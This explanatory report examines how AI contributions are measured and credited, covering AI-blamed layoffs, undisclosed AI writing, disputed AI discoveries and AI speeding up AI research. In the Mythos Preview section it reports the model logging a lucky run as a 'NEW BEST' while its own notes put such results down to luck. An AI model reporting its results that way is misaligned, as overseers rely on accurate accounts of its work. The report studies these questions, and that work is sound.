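Many products combine AI with human labor, so a single automation rate can hide how much of the work people did. *Former CEO charged with fraud for faking AI* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report about Presto, a company that claimed to automate drive-thru orders with AI but relied on outsourced workers for 70% of them. The 70% figure doesn't distinguish between correcting one item and taking the whole order.

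### AI as an explanation for layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

Total announced cuts fell 41% over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to the firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). AI's share rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because the total shrank. More than half of the fall in the total came from government, which had announced unusually large cuts in 2025.

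These counts record employers' explanations, which nobody checks against what would have happened without AI. If a company blames AI for 1,000 cuts but would have made 800 of them anyway because sales were falling, AI caused 200 of them. The counts can also be too low. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs tally of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The tally leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise, and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave.

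The monthly figures are also a poor guide to how fast AI is replacing workers, because they swing widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May and only 1,265 in October. In November they blamed it for 28% of cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), or about 21,000. AI did not become much less capable between May and October, but the swing could come from a few large announcements or from changes in which explanation executives prefer to give.

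Executives have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI. One expert interviewed for CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* (2026) said that some of these announcements are spin that investors like to hear. Another pointed out that a company may cut staff in one area to pay for AI projects in another. Those layoffs might not have happened without AI, but the AI isn't doing the work of the people who left. They therefore aren't evidence of what AI can do, even if the company is honest about its reasons.

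Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, describes similar behavior in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements by US public companies over five years. When announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts blamed on AI. AI replacing workers could explain this, but so could managers cutting costs to show a return on their AI spending. Some companies began cutting jobs before they invested, to free up money. Managers may have hoped that investors would reward the layoffs, but the average effect on share prices was close to zero.

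Companies give a different account on official forms. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing a mass-layoff notice whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none said yes, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among those companies.

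The forms are some evidence against the AI explanation, but they aren't decisive. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology responsible, which could attract unwelcome attention. Most of these notices also predate the spring 2026 surge in layoffs blamed on AI. California will soon provide another test. A law signed on September 30, 2026 requires employers to disclose more when AI causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

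Broader data suggest that AI has eliminated some jobs. Goldman finds that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, though these industries may differ in other ways too. In June, its model estimated AI's net effect as a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. Employers have blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 announced cuts a month in 2026. The similarity doesn't confirm either number, because Goldman estimated the net change in jobs, while the employers' figure counts announced cuts.

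There is less evidence of widespread replacement. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed corporate executives and found little sign of near-term job losses overall, although routine clerical roles were declining and larger companies expected cuts. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data don't show AI replacing workers on a large scale. Most executives in *Firm Data on AI* also reported no effect on employment, but NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* notes that they answered between November 2025 and January 2026. That was before most of the layoffs in question.

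AI has probably contributed to job losses in some occupations, then, but 142,393 is not an estimate of how many people it has replaced.

### Undisclosed use

People can also hide AI's contribution. *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often scientists use language models to write abstracts. The researchers analyzed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project how common it would have been in 2024 without language models. Words such as "delves" and "underscores" were far more common than projected.

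If a word appears in 5% of abstracts and the projection is 1%, then AI probably affected at least 4% of abstracts. By combining many such words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share could be much higher, because an AI-assisted abstract may contain none of these words. It could be somewhat lower if scientists picked up the words from reading AI-written text.

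The method estimates a total and can't prove that any particular author used AI. Some authors may have disclosed it elsewhere in their papers. The estimate also doesn't measure uplift, since a model might have written the whole abstract or only corrected its grammar. But it shows that researchers can't assume recent papers with no statement about AI are purely human work. Using such papers as a baseline causes the same problem as contamination in a trial.

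Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) gives one reason people keep quiet about using AI. In 13 experiments, disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. For instance, students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading about 16% less than one who disclosed nothing. Disclosing help from a human assistant reduced trust in the professor much less. Emphasizing that a person had reviewed the AI's work did not prevent the loss of trust.

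People trusted AI users even less when someone else exposed the AI use than when the users disclosed it themselves. Someone who expects to be caught is therefore better off disclosing, but anyone who doesn't has a reason to say nothing. The experiments mostly measured first reactions, and the loss of trust may shrink as AI use becomes routine.

Professional pride and fear for one's job can also lead people to understate how much AI helped. In the *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. About as many worried that it made them look replaceable. Many companies also allow only approved tools such as Copilot, and an employee who uses another chatbot anyway is unlikely to report how much it helped.

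Some people may understate AI's part without meaning to. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, asked husbands and wives separately how much responsibility they each had for household activities. Their answers usually added up to more than 100%, even for things like starting arguments, so pride can't be the whole explanation. Ross and Sicoly argue that people find their own contributions easier to remember. Someone who spends an afternoon revising a draft that a model wrote in ten seconds could easily overestimate their own share for the same reason.

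### Benefits that existing metrics miss

A company can also understate how much AI helps by measuring the wrong thing. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas told *Human Resources Director* about a company that uses AI to answer employees' questions about its handbook and their benefits. Its human-resources staff now have time for longer conversations with people about their careers. If the company judged those staff by how many questions they answered, they would seem less productive than before.

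Measuring only the time saved on old tasks also leaves out the value of new kinds of work. In the Google and MIT study, most scientists said AI gave them more access to insights from other disciplines. An idea borrowed from another field might take years to lead to a result, so a count of this year's papers would not include it.

Claims that AI has benefits the figures don't capture need evidence too, because anyone with disappointing figures can make them. A manager who expects AI to improve conversations could ask employees to rate their conversations before and after it is introduced. Choosing the measure beforehand makes it harder to pick whichever one happened to improve.

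### When a company wants the effect to look small

An AI developer usually wants customers to believe that its model adds a lot. In a safety report, the same developer may want to show that the model adds little to what an attacker could already do, because a large effect could delay the release or require expensive precautions.

Suppose people complete a difficult technical task 20% of the time with web search, 35% with last year's model and 40% with the new one (all figures invented). The marketing department can say that the new model doubles the success rate. The safety report can say that it adds only five percentage points to what people could already do with last year's model. Both statements are true, but on their own they would give readers very different impressions of the model.

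Developers sometimes have the opposite incentive. A developer can advertise a model's power by describing it as dangerously capable, and one that wants stricter regulation of its rivals may prefer to emphasize the risks. An incentive also doesn't show that a given report is wrong. But a developer that uses different baselines for customers and regulators should publish both comparisons for both audiences. Regulators could also ask for the results of any productivity studies that the developer used in its marketing.

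### What a credible claim should state

Anyone who says that AI improved a result should state at least:

- Task: what people did, how hard it was and what counted as success.
- Baseline: which people, tools and budget the claim assumes in the absence of AI.
- Comparison: how the evaluator estimated the result without AI, whether from a randomized trial, past records or people's own guesses.
- Failures: how many attempts there were, how many failed and which ones the evaluator left out.
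- Human labor: who prompted, corrected and checked the AI, and how long it took them.
- Who measured: who collected and analyzed the data, who paid for it and whether anyone else can check it.

The last item matters even for research that doesn't look like advertising. *AI & Jobs*, by the campaign group TechEquity, reviews 28 widely cited publications on the subject and objects that some of the most cited rely only on data from AI companies. Such data can be accurate, and outsiders often have no other way to see how people use a model. But the company decides what to release, and records of use don't show what happened in its customers' workplaces.

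For the report team, "AI made us 25% more productive" leaves out most of this. The team would do better to report that it finished 100 client reports last month that passed the manager's usual check, compared with the 86 it would have finished without the model, according to a projection from its earlier records. It could add that staff discarded 12 of the model's drafts and spent 300 hours checking the rest, and that the manager who bought the model did the counting.

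## Discoveries credited to AI that people had reached or were near

After an AI has found an enzyme or proved a theorem, the scientists involved can't repeat the search without the AI, because they now know the answer. Anyone assessing the AI's contribution has to rely on testimony and on documents such as earlier papers, dated drafts, prompts and training records. These can help show whether people already had the result, whether the AI could have got it from them, who did each part of the work and how soon someone else would have succeeded.

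### Searching for earlier work

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, runs a website that tracks which ones are still open. But people had already solved the ten problems, and GPT-5 had found their papers. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025).

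GPT-5 helped people find the proofs but added nothing to them. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that they came from the literature and pointed out how hard the literature is to search. Finding a paper in an hour when a mathematician might need a week, for example, is useful, but it is a much smaller contribution than solving a problem that no one had been able to solve for decades.

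The mistake came from treating a list of open problems as proof that nobody had solved them. A proper search has to look for the result itself, because earlier authors may have given it another name or proved something more general. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced a proof for Erdős problem 281, and a reader of Bloom's site noticed that the result follows from two much older theorems. Apparently nobody had combined them to solve the problem, but an expert who knew both might have done so quickly.

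Unpublished work is harder to find. An investigator can ask specialists and look through theses, conference talks and computer files with reliable dates. If a team says it had the result first but doesn't want to release its drafts yet, a neutral expert could confidentially compare them with the announced result.

Announcing a result that is already in print adds little to public knowledge. If the result exists only in someone's drafts, people were already able to find it, but the announcement may still have brought it to everyone else sooner.

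### Tracing what the AI had seen

Even if people had the result first, the AI may have found it independently, depending on what information it had been exposed to. The earlier work could have been in its training data, or the AI could have come across it in a web search during the task. A developer might also have trained the model on conversations in which users described unpublished research.

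If the developer saved the logs, it is easy to check whether a model found the earlier work through a web search. Checking whether the work was in the training data is harder. Dates sometimes rule it out, because a model can't have learned from a document written after its training ended. Otherwise, the developer can search the data for distinctive phrases or DNA sequences from the earlier work, although this may miss a paraphrase. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer's result or persuade the developer to let in an auditor.

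Information can also reach the AI through people. Suppose a researcher hears at a conference that a rival group is making progress with an unusual method, and then tells a team of agents to try it. Even if the agents do all the remaining work and their training data contains nothing by the rival group, they started with a valuable hint. Just learning that a problem can probably be solved can help a lot.

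Matching results are weak evidence of copying, because two groups that study the same virus correctly should find the same thing. Shared mistakes or arbitrary choices, such as the same odd nickname for a gene, are much stronger evidence.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) credits the company's AI model Claude with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a long row of DNA repeats. Anthropic calls it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

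Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that Anthropic's team gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. About 950 agent sessions then ran over 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 candidate families of partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review.

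The agents came across ART during a side investigation. One was examining the DNA next to an odd enzyme's gene and noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether known systems had similar ones and looked for earlier publications.

| Part of the work | People at Anthropic | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Asked for new reverse transcriptase systems | Followed up the unusual enzyme |
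| Supplying the method | Trained Claude in biology and wrote the brief | Planned the tasks and analyzed the DNA |
| Selecting among outputs | Reviewed the 19 reports | Narrowed thousands of candidates to 19 reports |
| Verifying the result | Directed the later analysis and did the lab work | Searched the literature, and wrote and ran the code for the later analysis |

Anthropic's descriptions of how Claude and the scientists divided the work vary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the announcement that the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". But the company's technical report describes a second phase, after the search, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These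 statements are compatible if the first covers only the search, but someone who read only the announcement would underestimate how much people did.

The result made the news in large part because the AI reportedly worked mostly on its own. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, presents it as a major advance for that reason, but notes that nobody knows what the enzyme system does.

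A brief can also contain a lot of expertise. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them, and he pointed out that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. An initial prompt could be a single sentence or ten pages of detailed strategy. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes another project with minimal human involvement beyond the information in the prompt, and it links to the prompt so readers can judge how much of the method people supplied. For ART, too, the exact wording of the brief is better evidence of what people supplied than any description of it as high-level.

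If most of the other 18 reports were dead ends, the people who picked out ART did an important part of the selection, but if most were just as promising, the agents did nearly all of it.

### Mestre's claim to have found the pattern first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the pattern. He told The New York Times that "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago." He first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. The team had not published its findings, so a literature search would have missed them.

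He also said the team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a story The Irish Times republished. The team used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre was concerned that the company had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any previously published work describing ART. It said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

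These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's statement about earlier work covers only published work, and Mestre says his was unpublished. He may have noticed the repeats first, and Claude may have found them independently.

Recul reports that Mestre later told CNN the two results are "essentially the same finding". He said he wasn't claiming, and couldn't demonstrate, that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. That could be true even if Anthropic's denial is completely accurate, because the company's biologists could have known where to look without anyone reading his conversations. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, gave this explanation some support when he told the Times that "Many of us know about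 these systems", though he may have meant the enzymes rather than the repeats.

Mestre's dated drafts could show whether he had the pattern first, but outsiders have not yet been able to compare them with Anthropic's result. It is harder to establish whether his conversations influenced Claude. The agent's log shows it counting the repeats, as expected if it found them independently, but the log might look much the same if training had made the model more likely to notice them.

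Anthropic could run a partial test by giving the same brief to a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's team began sharing its work. If that version also found ART, the conversations weren't necessary. If it didn't, the reason might be that it was a weaker model. An outside auditor could also check whether the training data included any text from Mestre's account.

Mestre's claim to have seen the pattern first is plausible but so far unverified. The idea that Claude learned it from him has much less support. The team's use of Claude shows only that Anthropic had some of the information, and the company denies training on it.

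### How soon others would have found it

Researchers had already looked beside reverse transcriptase genes for clues. *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes* (Sharifi and Ye, 2021) describes a tool that classifies these enzymes and lists neighboring genes. Sharifi and Ye ran it on all complete and draft bacterial genomes and made the results available for others to explore.

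Other biologists were also finding links between these enzymes and repeats. In *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* (2025), Tang, Ramirez and colleagues, including Mestre, described a different system, in which a bacterial reverse transcriptase makes repetitive DNA to defend against viruses. They also worked out what the system does and much of how it works, which Anthropic has not yet done for ART. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar to ART in some ways.

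This suggests that biologists would probably have published the ART pattern soon anyway. If Mestre is right, people had noticed it at least a year before Claude did, so Claude saved no time in finding it. But if his team would have published in March 2027, Anthropic's announcement gave other biologists the pattern about six months earlier. If Mestre's notes describe something different, the time gained could be longer, though enough groups were working on related problems that a gap of decades is unlikely.

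This estimate assumes that Anthropic's search didn't happen, but that people still had AI. Mestre's team used Claude for code and drafts, so its progress is an imperfect measure of what people could have done without AI.

### Whether noticing a pattern is a discovery

Some biologists accepted that the pattern was real but objected to calling it a discovery. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the chair and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high bar now, so that people will appreciate an AI's finding of a fundamentally new biological mechanism when it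 happens.

By that standard, ART falls short. Anthropic's scientists found that cells transcribe the repeats into distinct short RNAs, which suggests that the repeats have a function. But according to the technical report, its authors "have not shown that the [reverse transcriptase] is active", and there is no evidence that the system can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary.

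Others saw more value in the search. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and said it merited further investigation. The MIT Technology Review article argues that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot.

Japanese researchers reported the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and biologists needed about twenty years to show what they were for. Somebody had to notice the repeats, but most of the value came from later work. It would therefore be reasonable to credit Claude with noticing a pattern that no known publication had described. But the phrase "Claude-led discovery", which Amodei used for what he presented as a molecular machine, goes beyond the evidence.

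### A correct proof with disputed credit

With ART, it is unclear what the system does and who found it first. In mathematics, a computer can often determine whether a result is true without resolving who deserves credit for it.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof, so people can accept the result without trusting OpenAI's account of how it found the argument.

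The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes that account. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

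OpenAI could support its statement about the prompts by showing that the model had finished training before Buckmaster wrote them. Its denial that it saw his work may not answer all of his complaint, since people can hear which method a rival is using without reading the proof. The most useful evidence would be the first instructions OpenAI's staff gave the agents, and dated messages about why the staff chose the problem. If the instructions named the method, people supplied an important part of the solution, wherever they got it. If the instructions contained only the problem, the agents probably found the method themselves or learned it in training.

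On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). This stronger result suggests that they were close to solving the prize problem in September, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used their ideas. They also had about ten weeks to learn from OpenAI's proof, so the date of their proof can't show exactly how far they had got before then.

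Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof was itself heavily AI-assisted. OpenAI's agents may have solved the problem only a few months sooner than Buckmaster and Alpöge would have using AI, but possibly many years sooner than mathematicians working without it. A headline about whether "AI" or "mathematicians" solved the problem mixes up these two baselines.

### The public record for Erdős problems

Mathematicians have found a more precise way to describe AI's contributions. *AI contributions to Erdős problems*, a public wiki page that Terence Tao started, separates solutions that an AI produced largely by itself from those that people and AI worked out together. It also lists separately the cases in which AI found an existing solution or translated a human proof into a form that a computer can check.

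Under this system, the ten problems from October 2025 count as literature searches. The record also separates AI solutions with no known earlier work from those with known earlier work. Editors can move an entry when they learn something new, as with problem 281. These distinctions are more useful than a single count of problems that "AI solved", which would include both new proofs and successful searches for old ones.

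Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty, and some stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them. A problem from 1965 may have had only a few days of serious attention, so its age is a poor guide to how long people would have needed to solve it. A list of successes also doesn't show how many problems the AI failed to solve.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of record, because each problem has a number and a precise statement, and experts can usually agree on whether a proof solves it. A similar record would be harder to keep in biology, where there is no list of undiscovered enzyme systems.

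### Contribution statements, logs and decision records

The simplest remedy is a contribution statement that lists what the people and the AI each did. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues that disclosing what AI agents contributed helps readers assign credit fairly, but notes that scientists disagree about which contributions to disclose. Many authors disclose little more than that they used AI. *Disclosure is not documentation* recommends also recording which tasks the AI did, how people checked its output and how they remained responsible for the work.

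Disclosure statements depend on researchers' honesty and memory. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports that 17% of mid-career researchers in a 2025 *Nature* survey admitted using AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* finds that disclosure rates are rising. But a paper that discloses AI use doesn't reliably share its code or data, even when it names the tool and explains its purpose, so readers often have nothing to check the statement against.

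Saved logs are stronger evidence because they record what people asked for and what the AI produced. Some research software already helps with this. Campus Technology's *Anthropic, NVIDIA Move AI Agents Deeper into Scientific Workflows* (2026) describes Anthropic's emphasis on figures, code and computing environments that other people can trace. But logs can be enormous. The ART search used 215.6 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. One person would need about five working years to read that much at a normal speed, although software could search it for the important steps.

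Publishing everything would have other drawbacks. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even a modest writing project can produce hundreds of prompts, which the author would have to collect, organize and strip of private material. Some otherwise honest researchers might find it easier not to mention AI. Logs can also contain unpublished ideas, as Mestre's conversations did. Researchers could instead store the logs privately with reliable timestamps and show them to a neutral examiner if a dispute arises. That would preserve most of the evidence with far fewer drawbacks, but it would help only if both sides trusted the examiner.

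Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, December 3) that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, more detailed than a disclosure statement but less detailed than a full log, so that others can check those choices.

For ART, such a record might include who decided to study reverse transcriptases, what the team already knew about repeats near them, which agent flagged the pattern, who picked ART from the 19 reports, and why they passed over the others. A page or two would be enough to answer most questions about human direction, and far more people would read it than would read the logs.

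The record's main advantage is that researchers write down each decision when they make it, before they know which result will become famous or whether anyone will dispute it. They therefore have less reason to favor themselves or the AI, and they don't have to reconstruct months of work from memory. But the record still comes from people with an interest in the outcome, who could leave things out. Linking each entry to a timestamped log would make omissions easier to catch.

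A decision record could address part of the Navier–Stokes dispute if researchers also noted what they had heard about other people's unpublished work before choosing a method. Few teams will want to write that down, especially in a race for a million-dollar prize, so journals and prize committees would probably have to require it. Even then, the record couldn't show what was in a model's training data or a rival team's drafts.

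## How much AI companies' own models speed up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and help design the next models. People did all of this work before, so the companies have to work out how much the AI added. This also matters for safety, because AI that speeds up AI research could start a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one sooner. Google warned in a November 2025 report on its Gemini 3 Pro model that progress could become too fast for human oversight and governance to keep up.

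### The thresholds in companies' safety rules

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to a limited group of partners in April 2026, gives the version then in force. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation causes "dramatic acceleration of (e.g., doubling) the pace of AI progress", which Anthropic describes elsewhere as fitting two years of progress into one.

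Only acceleration caused by AI counts. If Anthropic doubled its pace by hiring researchers and buying chips, it would not have crossed the threshold. The company therefore has to estimate how fast it would be progressing without AI.

Google has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. It expects the two to appear together, but thinks either could raise some of the risks by itself. A company could double its pace while people still made every important decision, or it could hand its research to AI agents that worked no faster than its staff had.

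### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which staff spend 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes 12.5 days and the experiments still take 50. The project then takes 62.5 days, so it is only 1.6 times as fast as before.

In general, let p be the fraction of the original time that went to work AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that work becomes. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected work still takes 1 − p and the accelerated work takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

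Speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows how much depends on the work that AI leaves alone.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That work is 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Nine tenths | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

If half the work stays at its old speed, even instant coding can only double the overall pace. Making tasks four times faster doubles the overall pace only if those tasks make up at least two thirds of the work.

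AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses Gemini models to write and test code. *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, reports that AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%. By the formula, that calculation must have taken about 5% of the training time.

The formula assumes people do the same tasks in the same proportions as before, but plentiful AI labor can sometimes replace scarce computing power. Researchers with plenty of AI help might test their code for bugs more thoroughly before starting an expensive experiment, and waste fewer runs. If that cut the 50 days of experiments to 40, the project would take 52.5 days and the speed-up would be 1.9 instead of 1.6. AlphaEvolve has also found a way to schedule work in Google's data centers that frees an average of 0.7% of the company's computing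 power worldwide.

AI also leads people to do new kinds of work, which can be worth a lot or very little. And the formula can overestimate the speedup. If researchers use the time they save to request twice as many experiments and the company doesn't add chips, everyone waits longer for their experiments to run.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a bigger improvement on earlier models than the trend predicted, so Anthropic had to work out whether AI was responsible. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but said it was less confident in this than it had been for any earlier model.

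Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview. The tests consist of self-contained research tasks, and a model that fails them probably can't speed up research much. Mythos Preview passed, so the tests could no longer rule out that it would speed up research substantially. On one task, it made the code for training a language model 52 times faster, and Anthropic treats a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work.

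Anthropic relied mainly on a judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to staff, watched how they worked with Mythos Preview and concluded that it was not close to replacing them. The company published some of the model's failures to illustrate this. In one case, the model had finished making a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code. It recorded an unusually fast run as a "NEW BEST", although it attributed such results to luck in its own notes.

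Outside testers gave the model a machine-learning problem that researchers had solved but not published. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same. The result is impressive, but people had already shown that the problem had a solution and had set it up so that the model could check its ideas quickly, which is not the case in much of AI research.

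Anthropic also surveyed its staff. Of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the tools around it. A separate survey asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI at all. The answers varied widely and averaged about fourfold. (This was a geometric mean, which suits ratios. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4.)

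Staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, but Anthropic estimates that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It argues that this is because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one staff reported.

### What staff might have meant by fourfold

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the system card doesn't say what the survey asked. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, lists several things that a fourfold gain could mean:

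- Without AI, everyone would have to work four times as fast for the company to get as much done (serial labor acceleration).
- Without AI, the company would need four times as many similar people (parallel labor acceleration).
- Without AI, last week's work would have taken four times as long (current work acceleration).

People can also confuse these with the AI share.

Making everyone four times as fast is worth much more than having four times as many people, because people have to coordinate and can't always divide up a problem. The third meaning may imply the smallest gain, because last week's work may include "Cadillac tasks" that staff would have skipped without AI. The technical workers in METR's survey also reported larger gains in speed than in value.

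Redwood Research, an outside group, guesses with low confidence that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making its staff work 1.55 times as fast. It thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The system card gives little reason to prefer the fourfold figure, though, because Anthropic published neither the question it asked nor how long people spent answering it. Redwood suggests that an independent group survey employees who understand the different definitions.

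### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an exact figure for staff would have to be converted into a figure for progress. Redwood Research uses a simple formula for how quickly a company improves its methods:

Progress in methods = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. If staff become four times as fast and computing power stays the same, methods improve about 2.1 times as fast. But Redwood attributes only two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to using more computing power to train models, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about (2/3 × 2.1) + 1/3, or 1.8 times as fast.

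On these assumptions, overall progress doubles when staff work about 5.3 times as fast. According to Redwood, staff would need to be about eight times as fast in a similar model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's statement implies that doubling progress would take something like a fortyfold speedup, ten times its survey result. With Redwood's exponents, a fortyfold speedup would make overall progress more than five times as fast, so either Anthropic uses a very different model or its survey measured something much weaker than the speed of its staff. Redwood asks Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have outsiders review it.

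The exponents are educated guesses. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for staff somewhat plausible. If staff work four times as fast, that range gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 2.1 times. So people who accept the fourfold figure could still disagree about whether Anthropic had reached a doubling.

### An estimate from the amount of code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speedup without asking people how productive they felt. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa worked out what this increase implies about their total research output. The conclusions are his own, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

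He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI has not helped with the other half. He then uses a standard economic formula in which code and other work each have an exponent of one half:

Research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times.

This result is inconsistent with the bottleneck formula, which assumes that code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. Under that assumption, if coding originally took half of researchers' time, they would never want more than twice as much code, because they couldn't do enough other work to make use of it. Since they produced eight times as much, either extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, or much of the extra code is worth very little.

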